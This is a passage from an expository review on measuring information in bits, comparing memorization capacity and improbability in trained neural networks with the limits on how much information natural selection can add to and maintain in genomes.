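The researchers trained the main network for a few steps, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, restarted the main network from the reproduced weights, and repeated this cycle many times. Afterward, a small network with about 2,000 parameters could generate a main network that classified 94% of new digits correctly with no further training. Ordinary training reached about 98%. A version with 1,038-fold compression scored 79%, where guessing would score 10%.

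When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had captured how the weights were arranged and not just their typical sizes. But the repeated cycle steered the main network toward weights that were easy to compress. The experiment therefore shows that a good digit classifier can have a very short encoding, not that any trained classifier can be compressed 300-fold.

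### Separating memorization from generalization

Compression shows how few bits a behaviour requires. Measuring how much a network has retained from its training data requires a different kind of experiment, because a network can produce a correct output without having memorized it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a language model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?", which might have memorized the answer or calculated it.

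Random strings remove this ambiguity. If a computer picks every symbol in each string independently and uniformly at random, nothing a network learns from some strings helps it predict the others. A network that predicts a training string better than chance must therefore have stored information about that string.

Morris and colleagues measured how many bits a network had memorized by treating it as a compressor. Their strings were 64 tokens long, with 2,048 possibilities for each token, so a token contained 11 bits and a string contained 704. A model that assigns probability p to a string can encode it in about log₂(1/p) bits. If training reduces the code for one string from 704 bits to 100, the weights supply the other 604. The total memorized is the sum of these savings over all the strings.

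The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They trained each model for a million steps and repeated the experiment with increasingly large datasets. The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorized stopped growing at a limit that depended on the size of the model. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, equal to the full contents of roughly 36,000 strings.

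The ceiling on memorization averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when each weight took up 16 bits. Switching to 32 bits per weight doubled the file size but raised the average by only 9%, to 3.83, so the models used almost none of the added precision for memorization.

These ceilings are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the strings. Networks trained on the largest datasets had memorized less by the end of training than those trained on smaller ones, and the researchers expected longer training to close the gap. Unlike file size, the ceiling measures the most information about the data that a given training procedure can put into the weights, so it estimates the maximum transmitted information. It cannot exceed the file size.

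With ordinary text, Morris and colleagues had to subtract generalization. They used a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text, and measured the smaller network's memorization of a passage by how much it shortened the code beyond what the reference model could achieve. The measured memorization therefore depends on the choice of reference model, much as selected information depends on the baseline.

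In these experiments, networks memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. When the training text exceeded that capacity, they memorized less and predicted new text better. This may be because a network without room to store each passage separately has to store patterns that the passages share.

The researchers also tested whether networks could complete a passage exactly from its first 32 tokens, and the results supported this account. Networks trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage. Networks trained on large datasets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so their successes on training passages came from generalization.

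### How many bits per parameter

Estimates of memorization vary several-fold between experiments.

| Experiment | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) | Facts | About 2 |
| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* | Random numbers assigned to pairs of numbers | 2.9 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | Random strings | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | Random strings | 3.83 |
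| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

Theoretical work from the 1960s to the 1980s had already found a limit of 2 bits per parameter for single-layer networks. Allen-Zhu and Li's similar figure for language models became a common rule of thumb. According to Morris and colleagues, that figure relied on quantization, which may be one reason their own estimate is higher.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a task in which a network learns a random value from 1 to 512 for each pair of numbers in the same range. There are 262,144 pairs, and each value contains 9 bits. A two-layer transformer memorized 80% of its training examples.

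The lowest and most recent figure comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which reports 96 training runs on random labels, using the method of Morris and colleagues with six sizes of network. Capacity again rose roughly linearly with the number of parameters, but by only 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 if the fitted line is forced through zero. The networks were tiny, and the smallest memorized fewer than 5,000 bits. The experiment differed from the earlier one in both task and network design, so it is hard to say which difference lowered the figure.

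The results all show capacity growing with the number of parameters, but they do not support a single value of bits per parameter for all networks. A model with 8 billion parameters could memorize about 3.6 GB of data at 3.6 bits per parameter, but less than 0.8 GB at 0.78 bits. Either estimate is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in Morris and colleagues' random-string experiments was several hundred times smaller.

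### Trained and untrained networks of the same size

Training changes the values of the weights but not their number or precision, so a randomly initialized network takes up as much space as a trained one. With 16-bit weights, the 6.86-million-parameter network is always a 13.7 MB file, though it has memorized nothing before training and can hold about 25 million bits of random strings afterwards.

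*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* also describes networks in which training could change only the embeddings, the weights that convert symbols into numbers and back. The other weights stayed at their random starting values. These networks memorized just 5% of the number pairs, or 0.4 bits per trainable parameter. The frozen weights took up as much storage as trained ones would have, but held none of the memorized values.

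Encoding length can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, but it doesn't measure how well the network works. Computers generate the initial weights from a short number called a seed, so anyone with the seed and the initialization program can reproduce millions of random weights exactly. To reproduce the trained weights this way, they would also need the training data and would have to rerun the training. This encoding would be just as long if the data were random strings and the network had learned nothing it could use on new strings.

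## How far selection moves a population from chance, and how fast

A genome has the same capacity whether its sequence came from selection or from chance, so measuring selection's contribution requires a comparison with neutral evolution. Geneticists have made that comparison in bits since about 1960. Their limits on what selection can add range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation. Much of the disagreement is about how to define a bit and how to measure the selection needed to add one.

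### Kimura's link between load and bits

*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of its probability of arising by chance. This is the single-outcome form of selected information. Kimura related it to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better allele (a variant of a gene) replaces an older one. The loss occurs because most individuals are less fit than the fittest type until the replacement is complete.

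The relation is easiest to derive for organisms with one copy of each gene. Suppose a new allele has frequency p and fitness advantage s. The average individual falls short of the fittest type by s(1 − p), which is the load in one generation. Selection raises p at a rate of sp(1 − p), so a small rise dp takes dp/[sp(1 − p)] generations. Multiplying load by time gives dp/p, and adding this up from the starting frequency p₀ to 1 gives:

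total load = ln(1/p₀)

The advantage s cancels out of the total load because a more strongly favoured allele causes a larger load for a shorter time.

Without selection, an allele's chance of eventually taking over the population equals its current frequency, because every copy is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later copies. The information gained is therefore log₂(1/p₀), which is the total load divided by ln 2. If Lₑ is the load per generation, the gain per generation is:

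H = Lₑ/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Lₑ bits

An allele that spreads from a frequency of one in 1,024 to the whole population adds 10 bits at a total load of about 6.9, whatever its advantage. *Substitution load revisited* also identifies the starting frequency as the main factor in the maximum speed of adaptation the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived. Haldane assumed that a change in the environment makes existing variants beneficial. A new mutation starts from a single copy, so it adds more bits and has a higher load than a variant that is already more common.

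Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, put the load at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He used Haldane's rate of one substitution every 300 generations and his own hypothesis that evolution tends to adjust mutation rates and dominance to minimize the total load. He estimated a total gain of around 10^8 bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, and took this as the amount by which the organization of higher animals had improved over that of their Cambrian ancestors.

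The multiplication is correct if a generation lasts about a year, since 0.29 × 500 million is roughly 144 million. At ten years per generation, the total would be 14 million bits. But the number of bits per substitution looks too high. At one substitution every 300 generations, 500 million generations would produce about 1.7 million substitutions, so each would have to contribute 86 bits. By the derivation above, an allele would have to start at a frequency of about one in 10^26 to contribute that much, and no animal population is that large.

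The excess probably comes from dominance. In Kimura's calculation, mutant alleles are almost recessive, so while they are rare they hardly affect the fitness of diploid organisms, and they spread slowly and at a higher total load. If a typical allele started at a frequency of one in a million, it would contribute 20 bits, and the total since the Cambrian would be about 33 million bits.

The choice of baseline makes an even larger difference. Kimura's formula measures how unlikely a particular allele was to take over from its starting frequency. Over a long period of neutral evolution, though, mutation would keep reintroducing all four nucleotides, and a site would hold the favoured one about a quarter of the time. Against that baseline, replacing a nucleotide adds at most 2 bits, so 1.7 million replacements account for at most 3.3 million bits in the present genome. Kimura's total adds up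 the improbability of every takeover, which can be far greater than the improbability of the resulting genome.

### Worden's and MacKay's speed limits

In 1995, Robert Worden proposed a limit on how fast evolution can change the phenotype, an organism's observable traits. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) restates the limit and defends it against a result by the physicist David MacKay that allows much faster evolution.

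Worden measures "genetic information in the phenotype". A species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit of it than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights from ±10 kg to ±5 kg also adds one bit. If mating pairs average M offspring, the long-run gain across all traits under selection cannot exceed about log₂(M/2) bits per generation. This limit is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen.

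From this, Worden expects the design of the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation. Over the past 2 million years, at 20 years per generation, the human brain would have gained at most about 100,000 bits, which he argues is very little compared with the design information already in the mammalian brain. He acknowledges that his mathematics was not rigorous and that the limit can fail in the short term. For example, if moles lost their eyes but kept the genes for building them, a descendant species could recover this complex organ within a few generations.

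Worden's measure is also unusual because it depends on how narrow a distribution is, not on where it lies. A species whose average weight rose from 50 kg to 70 kg with the same spread would therefore gain no information. But it would gain one bit if drift eliminated brown eyes, even without any selection.

MacKay published a model of selection in 1999 and repeated the result in a 2003 textbook. Each genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √G bits per generation with recombination.

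The square root comes from the variation among random genomes. The number of good sites has a mean of G/2 and a standard deviation of √G/2, and the fitter half of the population averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. For a genome of 10^8 sites, selection therefore raises the average by about 4,000 good sites in one generation. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genomes and restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain about as much. Without recombination, descendants of the best few genomes soon take over the population, and further gains require new mutations.

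At first, each extra good site adds far less than one bit of selected information. In the first generation, 4,000 extra good sites raise the good share from 50% to 50.004%. If the sites are treated as independent, the KL divergence from a random genome is only about 0.46 bits across all 10^8 sites. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift from 50%, so the hundredth generation adds about 90 bits. If recombination keeps restoring the variation, the population goes from random to perfect in about 20,000 generations and gains 10^8 bits, an average of 5,000 per generation. MacKay's model therefore exceeds a limit of 1 bit per generation, even when the gain is measured by divergence.

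Worden's main reply is that fitness in real organisms is not a sum of contributions from separate sites. Protein folding, for example, is not a sum of separate contributions from amino acids. A chain of chemical reactions stops if any of its enzymes fails, so fitness is at least a product of many terms. He also points out that MacKay's model has only about G levels of fitness for 2^G genomes, and thinks it absurd that so many different organisms would be equally fit.

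The protein example is strong, because selection can't favor partly correct versions of a sequence that works only when many parts are right. The point about products is weaker, because MacKay's model uses only the ranking of genomes, and ranking them by a product of positive terms gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the terms' logarithms. MacKay also assumed only that many possible changes have small effects that combine approximately linearly, not that every site behaves additively. That assumption describes a trait such as height reasonably well but a new enzyme poorly.

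### Divergence in populations, genomes and traits

Hledík and colleagues replace these separate definitions of information with the KL divergence from neutral evolution, which they apply to three variables.

X is the state of the whole population, given as the frequency of every genotype. G is a single genome drawn at random from that population. Z is a trait of the individual with that genome, such as the activity of a gene or fitness itself. The three divergences always satisfy:

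D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z)

The proof uses the rule that the divergence of a pair of variables equals the divergence of one plus the average divergence of the other once the first is known. Applying this rule to X and G in both orders gives D(X) + D(G|X) = D(G) + D(X|G). Once the population is known, drawing a genome from it works the same way with or without selection, so D(G|X) is zero. D(X|G) cannot be negative, so D(X) must be at least D(G). The same argument shows that D(G) must be at least D(Z), because a given genome produces a given trait with the same probability whether or not there was selection in the past.

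The gaps between the levels can be large. Suppose selection keeps two alleles at equal frequencies. A randomly drawn genome is equally likely to have either allele, as it would be under neutral evolution with symmetrical mutation, so D(G) is zero. D(X) can still be high, because a small neutral population would usually have lost one of the alleles. More generally, D(Z) is lower than D(G) if different genotypes can produce the same trait value, or if selection also acts on other traits.

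Traits are usually the easiest level to measure, because a trait's distribution under neutral evolution is roughly its distribution among random DNA sequences. Experimenters have measured this distribution for gene activity by inserting random promoters (the sequences that switch genes on) into yeast and *E. coli*. If a healthy cell needs a gene's activity to stay within a narrow range, the share of random promoters that produce activity in that range determines how many bits selection has to supply.

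### The limit on gain per generation

Hledík and colleagues prove that the gain in D(X) in one generation cannot exceed kN⟨C⟩. N is the population size and ⟨C⟩ is the average cost of selection. If selection acts on one parent for each offspring, k is 1. If it acts on both parents in a sexual population, k is 2. The cost of selection in a population is

C = Σ x w log₂ w

where x is the frequency of each genotype and w is its fitness relative to the population average. If everyone is equally fit, the cost is zero. If the fitter half of the population leaves all the offspring, w is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, and the cost is 1 bit.

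Without selection, a genotype's chance of supplying the next parent is x, and with selection it is xw. C is the KL divergence between these two distributions for a single choice of parent. The next generation requires kN independent choices, so selection can shift the distribution of possible next populations by at most kNC bits.

Most of that shift may not last. The total effect of selection on a population's history is the divergence of the final state plus the divergence of the path that led to it, and only the first term counts towards D(X) at the end. If selection makes an allele spread faster but the allele would have taken over anyway, selection affects only the path.

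The formula implies that the cost C cannot exceed log₂ of the highest relative fitness in the population. In a stable population where the most successful pairs have M offspring and the average pair has two survivors, the highest relative fitness is M/2, so C is at most log₂(M/2). Worden's limit on information has the same form as this limit on C. The limit on information from Hledík and colleagues is kN times higher.

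### Why weak selection gives more bits for the same cost

The full factor of N is available only when selection is weak. If one individual in a population of 100 carries a new beneficial allele and no further mutation occurs, the allele would have a 1% probability of taking over by chance alone.

To make one individual's success certain in a population of 100, selection must let only that individual reproduce. Its relative fitness is then 100, so the cost is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The information gained is the same amount, because an outcome with a 1% probability has become certain. The yield is therefore 1 bit per unit of cost. Selection controlled all 100 choices of parent, but every choice went to the same individual, so together they determined only which individual succeeded.

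If the allele raises fitness by only 1%, the standard approximation gives it a 2.3% chance of taking over. The information gained is about 0.009 bits, and the total cost is roughly a hundred times smaller. The ratio is about 95 bits per unit of cost, close to the maximum of 100. The allele's frequency fluctuates much as it would by chance, and nearly all the effect of selection is on its final value.

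| Population of 100, one copy of the allele | Chance of taking over | Information gained | Bits per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1% | 0 | – |
| 1% fitness advantage | 2.3% | 0.009 bits | About 95 |
| Only the carrier reproduces | 100% | 6.6 bits | 1 |

Hledík and colleagues use this result to explain why the early limits were stricter. Kimura and Worden worked with deterministic models, which leave out drift. In such a model a favoured allele is certain to replace the others, so the model cannot represent selection that slightly improves the odds of the favoured allele at many sites at once.

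Kimura also used load instead of C. Load compares the average fitness with that of the fittest type present, even if that type is very rare. When one individual in a thousand has a 1% advantage, the load is about 1%, although almost everyone has the same fitness and C is close to zero. A limit of 1.44 bits per unit of load therefore does not imply the same limit per unit of C.

The new bound permits gains of up to 600 bits per generation, about two thousand times Kimura's rate, for an effective population of 10,000 with selection on both parents and a selection cost of 0.03 bits. A million generations at that rate would add 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier adaptation.

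### Keeping information against mutation

Selection has to continue after a population has adapted, because mutation keeps undoing the adaptation. Hledík and colleagues show this with a single site that starts out neutral. Once selection begins, D(X) rises over about 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate, and then levels off, but selection is still needed every generation to keep it there.

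Hledík and colleagues work out how much information a population can maintain at a single site for a given cost, but the general problem remains open. Strong selection removes each harmful mutation as soon as it appears and keeps the site at nearly one bit, which gives about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost. Under weak selection, the site holds only a small fraction of a bit, but the cost falls proportionally more. The site then maintains N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits per unit of cost, or approximately N/μ when mutation is rare.

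To test whether this still works for many sites at once, Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each. Each site could have either a beneficial allele, which multiplied fitness by 1.01, or a harmful one. Recombination shuffled all the sites freely. The starting genomes were random, so each had about 500 beneficial alleles. The researchers let the population settle for 5,000 generations, then recorded the distribution of the number of beneficial alleles over another 200,000 generations.

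Maintaining 88 bits required only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Each site contributed about 0.088 bits, which means it had the beneficial allele about two-thirds of the time instead of half. No single site would look strongly selected, but a genome with about 670 beneficial alleles is roughly eleven standard deviations above the random average, so chance would almost never produce one. Maintaining the same 88 bits with 88 sites at a full bit each would require about fifty times as much selection per generation, according to the strong-selection formula.

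How efficiently selection maintains information depends on recombination. In a larger set of simulations with 10,000 sites, weak selection with free recombination maintained about as much information as if the sites had been independent. Strong selection maintained less, because an allele's fate depended more on which other alleles happened to be in the same genome. Without recombination, populations maintained less information at every strength of selection.

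Watkins, who analysed selective breeding as a communication channel, had already found that populations without recombination can maintain only on the order of ln(N)/μ bits, however strong the selection. *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity* models genomes close to a limit of this kind but leaves out recombination, so it is a better guide to asexual microbes than to mammals.

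### The 25-megabyte argument

In 2007, Yudkowsky used a limit on selection to estimate how much of the human genome could be meaningful. His post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* starts with two parents who have sixteen children. In a stable population, only two can survive to breed, so selection eliminates seven-eighths of the possibilities, which he counts as 3 bits. For mammals, he puts selection at about 1 bit per generation and concludes that the whole gene pool can gain information no faster than that.

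In a stable population, selection must remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death, so Yudkowsky argued that a mild mutation ultimately causes as many deaths as a severe one. He summarized this as "one mutation, one death". Mammals make about one copying error per 10^8 bases in each generation. He reasoned that with 1 bit of selection to remove these errors, evolution could support no more than about 10^8 meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

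In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the argument mixed two senses of information. He imagined a programmer who can choose only K bits deliberately, and whose remaining code is random or follows mechanically from earlier code. In one sense the finished program contains at most K bits of meaningful information, but a reader could find far more than K useful bits in it. Yudkowsky agreed that copying a gene and then modifying it can produce more meaningful DNA than the information selection has supplied, but replied that selection still has to protect each of those bases from copying errors.

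Aaronson then reread the post and apologized. He had thought it multiplied a rate of gain by the number of generations since life began. The 25-megabyte figure came from the number of bases that selection could protect at once in a steady state. A program could contain any amount of useful code that follows from earlier code, but all of it would need continual repair if errors kept corrupting it.

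This argument was stronger, but simulations did not support it. Yudkowsky wrote a program in which individuals mated at random, each pair had four children and the fitter half of the children survived. The results did not match his bound. Wei Dai, another commenter, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the amount. Yudkowsky's argument implied that it would only double.

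The LessWrong Wiki attributes the error to assuming that each death removes one mutation. Even if every mutation eventually leads to one death, a single death can remove many mutations, because the individuals that fail to breed tend to carry more mutations than average. Suppose an average genome has n harmful mutations. With random mating, the number varies by about √n between individuals, so eliminating the half of the population with more mutations lowers the average by roughly √n.

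As a rough calculation, if all 3 billion bases of the human genome were meaningful, each copy would pick up about 30 new errors per generation. If only the half of the population with the fewest errors reproduced, the average number of errors per genome, n, would fall by about 0.8√n, which equals 30 when n is around 1,400. The population could therefore hold steady at about 1,400 errors per genome, with more than 99.9999% of the bases correct.

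Recombination is essential here too. When another commenter switched the program to asexual reproduction, the population supported 6 bits at a mutation rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 bits at 0.05, and 27 bits at 0.025. Each halving of the mutation rate roughly doubled the number of bits, as Yudkowsky had predicted. His reasoning worked for asexual populations but not for the mammals he applied it to.

Yudkowsky added a note to the post withdrawing the calculation. He still thought that gains of around one bit per generation fitted the history of life, and that most human DNA was probably junk, but he asked readers to cite other evidence for these views. The simulations don't show that the whole genome is meaningful either. They assume that selection ranks every individual perfectly by genetic quality, while in nature many deaths have nothing to do with genes. But the comparison of 240 mammals found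 at least 332 million constrained bases in the human genome, more than three times the limit he had calculated.

### Rate of gain, amount maintained and amount stored

Yudkowsky's argument begins with bits per generation, moves to the number of bases that selection can protect, and ends with a file size. These three quantities need separate limits. The rate of gain is how quickly divergence from neutral evolution can grow. The amount maintained is the divergence that remains once mutation and selection balance. The amount stored is the capacity of the genome.

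In the simulation with 1,000 sites, the population at equilibrium maintained 88 bits and gained none per generation on average, while each genome had a capacity of 1,000 bits. The 88 bits were spread over all 1,000 sites, so cutting the genome to 88 sites would have destroyed most of that information. Because maintained bits can be spread over many sites, dividing a limit on them by two gives a limit on the number of useful bases only if selection specifies each useful base completely.

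Only the human genome's capacity, about 6.2 billion bits, is well known. The bound would allow 600 bits per generation under favourable conditions, but nobody has measured the actual rate, and the amount of information maintained is also unknown. Hledík and colleagues note that N/μ is much larger than the genome in typical populations, so under ideal weak selection, genome size might limit the information maintained more tightly than mutation does. Interactions between genes, linkage between neighbouring sites and strong selection all reduce what a real population can maintain.

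## How improbable trained networks are

Measuring selection on a genome requires a model of neutral evolution. For a neural network, the training program specifies the baseline, which is the distribution of starting weights. Anyone can draw untrained networks from this distribution and test them, but no feasible number of draws would produce a working language model, so the probability of drawing one has to be estimated indirectly.

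### Measuring the region around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate a trained network's *local volume*, the probability that a randomly initialized network falls in the region around the trained one where behaviour is nearly the same. They test how far the weights of the trained network, called the anchor, can move before its behaviour changes noticeably.

To compare behaviour, they run the anchor and an altered copy on the same held-out inputs. For each input, both networks assign probabilities to the possible outputs, such as the next word in a text. The altered network counts as behaving the same if the average KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is below a tolerance, normally 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). The region consists of every network that can be reached from the anchor in a straight line without exceeding the tolerance along the way.

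To measure the region, the researchers pick a random direction in weight space and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the tolerance, which is the region's radius in that direction. In two dimensions, the area of such a region is proportional to the average of r² over all directions. With n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ.

The exponent makes this average very hard to estimate. In a network with 31 million weights, a direction with a 1% longer radius counts about 10^134,000 times as much. Nearly all of the average comes from a few directions with exceptionally long radii, which a sample of 100 or 1,000 directions will almost certainly miss.

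Suppose a region has 1,000 dimensions and extends 1 unit from its center along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a line from the center in a random direction runs partly along every axis, so it passes the limit of the short axes and leaves the region at a radius of about 1.4. An estimate based on typical directions would be too small by a factor of about 10^850.

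Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with statistics from Adam, a form of gradient descent that keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. A weight with small gradients usually has little effect on behaviour, so the region probably extends further in its direction. They sample such directions more often and divide by a factor to correct for this. For Pythia 31M, the corrected estimate was several standard deviations above most of the uncorrected samples.

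The last step is to weight the region by the initialization distribution, usually a Gaussian (bell curve), because ordinary volume can be infinite. In the digit images that Scherlis and Belrose used for testing, several pixels are always blank, so their weights can take any value without affecting the output. Scherlis and Belrose therefore add up the distribution's probability density along each direction, and the total is the local volume.

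The volume estimate may still be far too low, but it is very unlikely to be much too high. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m. A smaller volume corresponds to more bits, so the estimate in bits is approximately an upper limit.

### How local volume changes during training

Scherlis and Belrose tested the method on three networks: a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,810 weights, a version of the image classifier ConvNeXt with 3.4 million weights, and Pythia 31M. They examined Pythia at several points in its training.

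Pythia's local volume dropped rapidly early in training and then declined smoothly. Its behaviour therefore became less and less probable under random initialization, as expected if training adds selected information.

The researchers also trained a "poisoned" ConvNeXt network to generalize badly, by rewarding good results on the ordinary training images and bad results on a separate set. By the end of training, it had a smaller local volume than the normal network, even when the researchers measured behaviour only on clean training images, where the two networks performed alike.

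For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's results on new images began to diverge sharply from its results on the poison set. Scherlis and Belrose think the poison objective first slowed learning and later caused overfitting.

The worse network thus ended up with more selected information. It had to classify the training images correctly while failing on similar ones, and few settings of the weights do both.

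### Why Pythia's bits exceed its storage

The estimate for Pythia 31M is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. That is 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits a weight takes up at full precision or the 16 bits it takes up in the half-precision format common for language models.

Part of the excess probably arises because the estimator tends to understate the volume. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

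The Gaussian baseline may also add bits when weights grow during training. Starting weights cluster around zero, so large values are improbable even if the network doesn't need them to be precise. At the same precision, a weight that ends up k standard deviations from zero takes about 0.72k² more bits than a weight near zero, which is 6.5 bits at three standard deviations and 18 bits at five. If the starting weights instead came from a uniform distribution over a fixed range, a trained weight well outside that range would have zero probability and therefore an infinite number of bits.

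The amount of selected information depends on the scale of the starting weights, which the programmer chooses. Two programs could produce identical trained networks, but the selected information would differ if one program drew its starting weights from a wider distribution.

Tolerance also matters, and its effect is easier to calculate. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance for Pythia, the volume changed roughly in proportion to the tolerance raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. A bowl-shaped cost would produce this scaling, because divergence would grow with the square of the distance from the anchor. A hundredfold tighter tolerance would then make the radius ten times smaller in every direction. With 31 million dimensions, the volume would fall by a factor of 10^31,000,000, which adds about 103 million bits, or 3.3 bits per weight.

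Loosening the tolerance has a similarly small effect. At 10 nats, a thousand times the normal tolerance, a network could behave completely differently from the anchor, yet the same rule would still leave about 34 of the 39 bits per weight. Precision alone cannot explain the total, because a 32-bit number cannot hold 39 bits of precision. Some of the bits must come from the estimator's error or from the growth of the weights.

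The definition of the outcome matters more than any of these corrections. The 1.2 billion bits measure how improbable it is to land near this particular copy of Pythia, but many networks elsewhere would do equally well. If a layer has 1,000 interchangeable neurons, reordering them gives about 2^8,500 equivalent networks, and counting them all would remove about 8,500 bits. Networks that make different predictions but have an equally low loss would also count as doing equally well. The probability of doing at least as well as Pythia is therefore higher than the probability of landing near it, by an unknown amount.

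### Does gradient descent favour common solutions?

Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and some generalize much better than others. The *volume hypothesis* holds that the settings that generalize well take up much more of the space of possible weights. If so, choosing at random among all the networks that fit the data would usually produce one that generalizes well, even without any special bias toward such networks in gradient descent.

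In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested how closely gradient descent matches this kind of random choice. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training, which uses random batches.) They trained a network a million times, on 10,000 images each time, to tell odd digits from even ones. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images, and treated each pattern of 100 labels as a separate function. There are 2^100 possible functions, about 10^30.

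For comparison, they estimated how often a randomly initialized network would produce each function, given that it fitted the training images. Under both methods, the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. The two methods' probabilities for each function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. On average, the trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the new images, and the random ones 1.61%.

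The agreement is impressive, but Mingard and colleagues approximated the random networks mathematically instead of drawing them, and the approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also found smaller differences that depended on the type of optimizer and its settings.

Testing the hypothesis with real draws requires much smaller training sets. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues used guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. They found that, with small training sets, the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent.

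Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison was flawed because Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from unusually large weights. These produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and training nearly stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell 0s from 7s using 16 images. With the large starting weights, gradient descent scored 83.6% on new images and guess-and-check scored 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent scored 96.3%.

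Guess-and-check did not improve, because in these networks rescaling a layer changes the size of the outputs but not which output is largest. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted all the training images. Further training still improved their results on new images in almost every case. The better solutions must therefore have been a small share of the networks that fitted the data.

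Other experiments supported the volume hypothesis. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used methods from physics to compare the volumes of good and bad solutions. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that the most common kinds of network with low training loss generally outperformed those that gradient descent found.

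### The effect of training-set size

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko noticed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that the conflicting experiments had used very different amounts of data. Guess-and-check was tested with at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues used much larger sets. Guess-and-check cannot be used on sets that large. Sixteen coin flips match 16 yes-or-no labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, but random guesses at 600 labels with ten options each would all be right only once in 10^600 attempts.

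Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the space of weights. The walk increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often, so it eventually reaches very rare ones. The more strongly it has to avoid a combination to equalize the visits, the more volume that combination occupies. To make this practical, the researchers used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1.

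They then compared the most common test accuracy among networks that fitted all the training images with the accuracy gradient descent achieved. The figures below are for the simplest of their three network designs, which has about 76,000 weights.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Gap | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
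| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap was smaller with 600 training images than with 30 for all three designs and both sets of images, but it did not always shrink steadily. For a deeper network classifying digits, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Gradient descent still had a clear advantage with 600 images.

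This pattern would reconcile the earlier results. With little data, the networks that fit vary widely, and gradient descent tends to find unusually good ones. With more data, fewer kinds of network fit, and a random choice among them comes closer to what gradient descent finds. The close agreement that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images fits this explanation, although their task and method differed. It is less clear whether the trend extends to large language models, since Pakman and colleagues tested only small networks with two-valued weights.

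The effect of network size is less consistent. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network helped gradient descent but not guess-and-check, and that deepening it tended to hurt both. In the experiments of Pakman and colleagues, random solutions generally improved with width. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network.

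### Improbable but typical

An outcome can be extremely improbable under the baseline and still be the most likely one among those that fit the data. Suppose a random network fits the training data with probability 2^−1,000, and a quarter of the networks that fit compute the same function f. The baseline probability of f is then 2^−1,002, which corresponds to 1,002 bits. Yet choosing at random among the networks that fit would produce f one time in four.

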